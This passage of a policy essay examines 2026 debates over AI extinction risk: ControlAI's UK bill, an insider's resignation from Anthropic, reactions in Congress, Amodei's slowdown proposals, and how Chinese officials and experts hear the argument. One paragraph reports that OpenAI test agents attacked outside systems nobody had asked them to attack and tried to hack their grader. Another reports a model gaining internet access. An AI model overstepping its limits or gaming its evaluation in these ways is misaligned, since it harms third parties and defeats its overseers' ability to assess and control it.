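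The campaign's language also changed when it moved from a statement to a bill. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would ban superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill defines the forbidden systems by their capacity to damage the United Kingdom's security by making its authorities ineffective. Sobel told the Commons that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". This applies the fear of foreign domination to the AI itself, which gives a legislator worried about sovereignty a reason to stop superintelligence at home and nothing to gain by building it first. Bills of this kind very rarely become law in Britain without government support.

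ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition and says that more than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign on extinction risk. The text those lawmakers signed doesn't mention a prohibition, so the website can make support for one look stronger than the signatures justify. ControlAI also counts more than 30 Canadian supporters.

In the United States, ControlAI reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most were staff, since lgonza and the co-author put the number of members at 18 over about nine months. ControlAI openly asks for a global ban there and refuses to support a moratorium on data centres, because it wouldn't prevent extinction. Its account of the American work includes the number of briefings and constituent messages, but not the number of supporters. This omission would be expected if the argument works better in countries that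 can't win the race, though the American campaign also started later and had fewer people.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views within a week, according to Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

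Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that admission the next morning.

In these posts the race was between companies, and nobody stood to gain lasting power by winning it. Hubinger also gave other outcomes a substantial chance. His estimate was much closer to the odds AI researchers have given in surveys for years than to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

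Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, most of them Democrats, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their remedies varied widely:

- Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build in a kill switch.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar prepared a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
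- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "prudent policymaking" and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

The leaders of the House, which had four working days left before the November elections, gave no sign of hurrying.

The movement for a ban started before Coxon's posts. Perrigo (2026) reported on the British and American bills in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* a few hours before Coxon's announcement spread. The best evidence that the resignation itself moved legislators concerns a different bill. According to LaCasse, sources told the news site Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill largely because of Coxon. Cruz and Thune are Republicans, and Thune leads the Senate, so interest extended beyond the usual sponsors.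 But the sources were anonymous, and Klobuchar promised only "commonsense guardrails".

The same warning put some officials off. One senior House Democrat told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility, but still favoured a special committee on AI. Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a recurring panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Most security practitioners in the 2026 survey also thought extinction very unlikely.

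### Incidents, insiders and faster progress

Smith admits not knowing why Coxon's post spread so far. Other insiders had said similar things. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic earlier in 2026. In February 2026, the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest to date drew about 300 people in London, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. By September, neither the danger described nor the kind of person describing it had changed much, so something else must account for much of the difference in response.

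Events are the most likely explanation. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Amodei, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet. Anthropic and other companies had also had milder incidents.

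The attack had political consequences without any help from Coxon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and called the company's conduct "reckless". In August the White House had shared the outline of a voluntary security framework with several AI companies.

AI had also become visibly more capable. Smith mentions that it had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: first, faster progress, and second, the July attack. He had thought for some time that politics was too slow. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

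The messages still mattered. The attack happened in July, but the rush of proposals in Congress came in September, after two insiders, Coxon and Hubinger, told the public what they thought such systems might eventually do. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a specific harm that forces a wider problem onto the agenda. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful material on Instagram. Her father's campaign helped lead to a law that regulates online platforms much more broadly. Someone has to explain which wider problem such an event illustrates, and Coxon and Hubinger may have done that for the July attack.

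Coxon's and Hubinger's positions inside the industry probably helped too. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic after only four months there, and Hubinger criticised the company's readiness while still working for it. A ControlAI campaigner who said the same things would not be giving up anything comparable. These effects cannot be separated precisely, because the incidents, the progress and the resignation all came within about ten weeks.

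### Doubts about the motives

Some people think talk of extinction mainly helps AI companies. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. From the right, in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of spreading fear for years to shape the industry's rules in its own interests.

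In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about extinction did not consistently lose interest in everyday harms, which is evidence against Lennard's worry about distraction. The experiments tested readers, though, and Congress has much less time than they do. Even so, the extinction warnings had not pushed aside the issue of data centres in the week of Coxon's resignation, when a narrow bill on them was the only AI measure that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the House floor.

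García Martínez hears the accusation of hype from parliamentarians and calls it a fair concern. She answers that independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio give the same warnings, and that some employees have given up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Coxon wrote that executives tend to soften their language in public and sound more frightened in private.

This defends the individuals well but the companies less well, because a company can profit from a warning its leaders believe. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A smaller rival might read that as a promise to keep Anthropic in front. The accusation fits industry-wide limits on pace better than the state laws, because SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were both written to burden only the largest developers.

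The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He welcomes a large British study in which the extinction message largely failed. This was probably the Social Change Lab's trial with 3,467 British adults, which *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes. On the trial's index of willingness to act, the environmental harm message scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

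Those results make it hard to accuse ControlAI or Soares of choosing their message by testing it on the public, since a campaigner who did that would have stopped talking about extinction. The accusation better fits groups that recommend talking about jobs or children because those themes tested well. Those groups can reply that they care about these harms too, and that every campaign chooses which of its real concerns to mention first.

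### What slowed down

The clearest slowdowns in this record followed incidents at one company, OpenAI. On 18 August 2026, three weeks before Coxon resigned, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, Axios reported that month. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. That failure prompted the second pause, though public alarm may have made OpenAI more careful.

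Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Smith reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly agreed. OpenAI told Congress that it wanted mandatory national safety rules, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported worldwide standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

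This went well beyond anything the heads of these companies had signed in 2023. But the only step Anthropic promised to take by itself was the first, and on-site evaluators don't slow development unless they find a reason to slow it. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast".

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still outlining what a law should contain: speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, audits, and risk assessments. Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Of the two fears in the binary framing, loss of control persuaded him to go slower, while authoritarian dominance limits how much slower he is willing to go. He also thinks that careful developers can build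 AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

President Trump's statements changed over the same months. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. The White House also issued an accord that, Amodei writes, recommended that the whole industry take steps like his. It also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

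This sequence supports only limited conclusions, because Trump was speaking to different audiences and an election fell in between. He also had to respond to the July attack, the insiders' warnings and a worried Congress, so nobody can say which of them led him to accept some guardrails. His condition about China stayed much the same throughout. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American primacy in technology as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. On that view, Trump can admit that AI is risky and still refuse to slow down as long as he thinks China would keep going.

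## How Chinese officials and experts hear the argument

An agreed slowdown needs China's government to take part, and many Americans think they know that it won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears. It holds that the United States must slow down before it builds something nobody can control, but can't do so unless China does too, and China won't, so the United States can't. Thompson adds that many people who defend American strategy this way start by admitting they are not China experts.

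An American who hears "dominance or extinction" can hope to be on the winning side, but a Chinese official who hears it from an American will probably assume that the United States would dominate, so both outcomes are bad for him. If he believes the warning, he could conclude that both countries should stop, or that China must not come second. If he doesn't, he may ask what the American gains by saying it.

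### Whether the two endings seem plausible in China

Much Chinese commentary is closest to the replacement doctrine, in which AI changes economies without overturning the order of states. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026) describes AI as first of all an advanced tool that people create and keep developing. Zhou thinks the competition is fierce, but describes it as a contest over models, electricity and rules. Zhou cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 that anyone can download, which came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking. Zhou sees cheap, open models like this as a challenge to American companies that keep theirs closed.

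Other Chinese scholars doubt that the American approach to AI will succeed. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao dismissed "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, because renaming the technology would not fix its weak effect on productivity outside the tech sector. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng expects the American "AI bubble" to burst, although he is gloomy in places about what AI will do to humanity.

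Extinction seems even less plausible to many people in China. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes doomsday warnings as "remote and distinctly Western" to many there. The reporter suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. An official who trusts that response to work has little reason to fear extinction. To persuade such an official, a campaigner would have to explain why a superintelligence might foresee the shutdown and prevent it.

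People in China do discuss superintelligence, though. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Even so, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced that human-level AI is coming but not that something far more capable will follow. If this one analyst's impression is right, these companies expect valuable products and large job losses, but not a system that could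 overpower a state or escape its control.

Alibaba may be an exception. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* calls its chief executive China's first evangelist for superintelligence, but also describes a "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. The newsletter ChinaTalk ran a version of the article, by afra, as *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*. ChinaTalk's editor thought the chief executive seemed sincere but suspected that investors were a bigger reason for the change, since Alibaba's shares had jumped on its cloud growth and spending plans.

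### The essay in Qiushi

A much blunter warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

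Qing Yuan's warning is one sentence at the end of a list, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that misjudges a situation and escalates a conflict. The essay therefore uses a multi-outcome framing, with the threat to survival as its most alarming item. Qing Yuan also worries about dominance, but the concern is commercial and diplomatic. A few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, while most developing countries have little say in the rules.

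Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown. The essay recommends better safety technology, emergency plans, red lines and permanent human control of AI, but also reasonable room for industry to experiment. International cooperation would start with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Unless the red lines were strict, a government could follow all this advice without delaying any AI model. Qing Yuan also tells governments to give up "black-and-white" thinking, but the objection is to a single regulatory model for every country, not to predictions of doom.

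Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The essay partly supports that reading. Qing Yuan treats a July speech by President Xi Jinping as the basic guide to the subject, but the quoted parts are about opportunities, "governance challenges" and keeping AI safe and controllable. Qing Yuan does not attribute the sentence about human survival to Xi.

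On 27 November the journal's website published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which repeated the warning word for word and directed readers to the full essay. The editors were therefore probably aware of the warning, but that doesn't make it government policy.

### A shared danger or a way to stay ahead

When the head of an American AI company says that AI could kill everyone and that development should slow, Chinese listeners can take this as a sincere warning about a danger that threatens China as much as the United States. In that case, it makes sense to compare evidence and discuss limits. Or they can take it as an attempt to stop the race while the United States is ahead.

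In September 2026, Chinese officials and state media mostly took the second reading. After Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

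Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a more personal version in a blog post that went viral that month. Liu fears a future in which a few companies control the most advanced AI and everyone else makes do with feeble systems (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He asks readers to guess whether that would happen if Anthropic controlled the best AI forever, and says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it cheap and open. He fears dominance by an American company, and his remedy is to spread advanced AI more widely. A campaigner who thinks nobody can control such systems would find that remedy dangerous.

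American policy gives Chinese officials some grounds for suspicion. Qing Yuan complained in the essay about repeated rounds of unilateral export controls. On the day it appeared, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips again, this time including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Amodei has proposed both denying chips to autocracies and slowing down. Soviet officials complained similarly in 1946, when the United States wanted inspectors admitted before it gave up its bombs.

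An official who already suspects that American safety warnings are a trick to preserve an American lead will hear "we win or we all die" as confirmation, because the speaker wants both safety and that lead. "Whoever wins, everyone dies" is harder to dismiss as a trick, provided the speaker also wants American companies to stop.

Some of the distrust may have little to do with AI. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) describes a widespread assumption that other people are out to get you, and a nationalism rooted in memories of foreign humiliation. alkjash, a Chinese-American writer who grew up mostly in the United States, relies on family conversations and Chinese popular media, and labels the essay "intuitions and anecdotes".

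Both readings can be partly right. Qing Yuan accepts that AI could threaten human survival and also blames export controls for destroying trust, which makes it hard for the great powers to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. An official who agrees with Qing Yuan needs some sign that the United States would accept limits on itself, rather than a more frightening description of the danger.

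### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chinese companies are racing to build better models. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that people at Chinese labs widely see slowing development as too costly. They estimate that each of the main companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Both run a safety organisation that is seeking funding and wants to work with these labs, so they have an interest in pointing out the shortage, but they also talk to the labs' employees. Liu describes the same pressure from inside DeepSeek. He expects AI to match his specialist programming within a year, and writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would end his career even if he held back.

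The evidence about the government is thinner. Thompson notes that several AI experts insisted for a long time that neither China's government nor its labs were "AGI-pilled". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes a Chinese policy text that encourages people to "explore pathways" towards AGI. But the text lists AGI alongside robots, swarms and several other technologies, which doesn't sound like a crash programme. Still, Qian's subtitle, "Without looking like it", suggests that a country could make progress towards AGI without announcing a race.

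Chip purchases are ambiguous evidence of whether Beijing believes the argument. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American rules let them buy, while China built up its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and permanent defeat for whoever came second, would have good reason to buy every chip it could. The low orders suggest that Beijing doesn't expect this, or that it worries more about depending on a rival for chips.

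None of this shows a Chinese state project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, though a secret one might leave few public signs. American talk of a race could still help create such a project. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, said in December 2025 that he was thankful China did not seem very convinced about AGI. In a remark that Qian quotes, he warned that the later a country catches on, the worse the consequences for it, and that dangerous outcomes were "very possible". Leaders who become convinced when their country is already behind may think they have to take bigger risks, such as cutting safety work or sabotaging the country ahead. Nobody has measured how much American speeches influence Chinese planning, and Chinese leaders also learn about AI from their own scientists and companies.

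### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

The two governments resumed official talks on AI in September 2026 after a two-year halt. When Xi visited Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lee points out that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said China's position was the same.

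The two governments disagreed slightly even over what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's choice of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

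The same thing happened on a larger scale after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI (quoted by jacquesthibs). Bessent gave more detail. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI.

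| | American account | China's official account |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" | Xi said what the two countries should do |
| Danger named | AI acting alone in major military operations | "Safety risks" of AI, with no examples |
| Human control | People take part in military decisions | AI always remains under human control |
| Competition in AI | American labs need to keep their lead | No mention |
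| Extinction | No mention | No mention |

Xinhua neither contradicts the American account nor confirms an agreement on AI, though it does report another agreement, to draw up a plan for stable relations. The American account is unclear about what the guardrails cover. Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then described a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would let an AI system choose targets in a small operation. Ordoñez (2026) reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* that Trump had few results to show beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues.

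It is also unclear whether the leaders discussed superintelligence in the usual sense. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), an aggregator's summary and so a weak source, reports that Trump said they had discussed it with great interest but had not defined it. Since his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, they could have been talking about anything from chatbots to a system smarter than any human.

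Xi's words changed very little that autumn. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he had called for the two countries to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's report of what Xi told Trump three days after the Qiushi essay did not reflect any new policy the essay may have signalled.

American officials specified the danger of accidental or automated war, which the security practitioners in the IST survey also feared. Two governments that disagree about extinction can still agree to keep a human in charge of military operations. But such a rule would not slow frontier AI, and Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would not affect the rule.

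### Whether someone should frighten China

The economist and blogger Noah Smith wrote in the subtitle of his September essay on AI safety that sceptics needed a proper scare and that "we need to make CHINA properly scared."

The game theory example gives this claim some support, because a government that sees more danger in racing alone has less reason to cheat on a deal. But if China's leaders think defeat is as bad as extinction, they should still race unless they expect the United States to hold back. Fear may therefore be necessary for an agreement but not sufficient. An American official who frightens Beijing while promising to stay ahead gives it less reason to expect American restraint.

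Fear could also speed up the race. Ball worries that Chinese leaders who came to believe in superintelligence might conclude that they had underinvested in it. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned in September that the two countries' race for supremacy could drive all of humanity "off a cliff".

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, argues that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), he draws a parallel with climate change, where he thinks Chinese leaders became genuinely convinced of the danger after a turning point in the late 2000s. Worry about imported oil and gas explains some of China's investment in clean energy, but in his view it can't explain the country's effort to move away from coal, which it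 has in abundance.

China's response to climate change shows that Beijing can take a global danger seriously and spend heavily on it. But China could respond by building solar panels and electric cars, which it also sells abroad. Slowing AI would give it no comparable product and, unlike cutting emissions, would risk giving its rival a decisive military advantage. Chan's advice still seems more practical than trying to frighten China from abroad, because a warning from Zeng Yi or *Qiushi* is much harder to dismiss as an American plot.

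Thorbecke's goal for the official talks is modest. She wants each government to learn enough about the other's fears, and how it is managing them, to keep suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". She also wants the talks kept separate from the wider economic contest, so that neither side uses existential risks as leverage. Keeping them separate will be difficult when chip controls and AI safety come up at the same summits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they still have a trade truce to settle.
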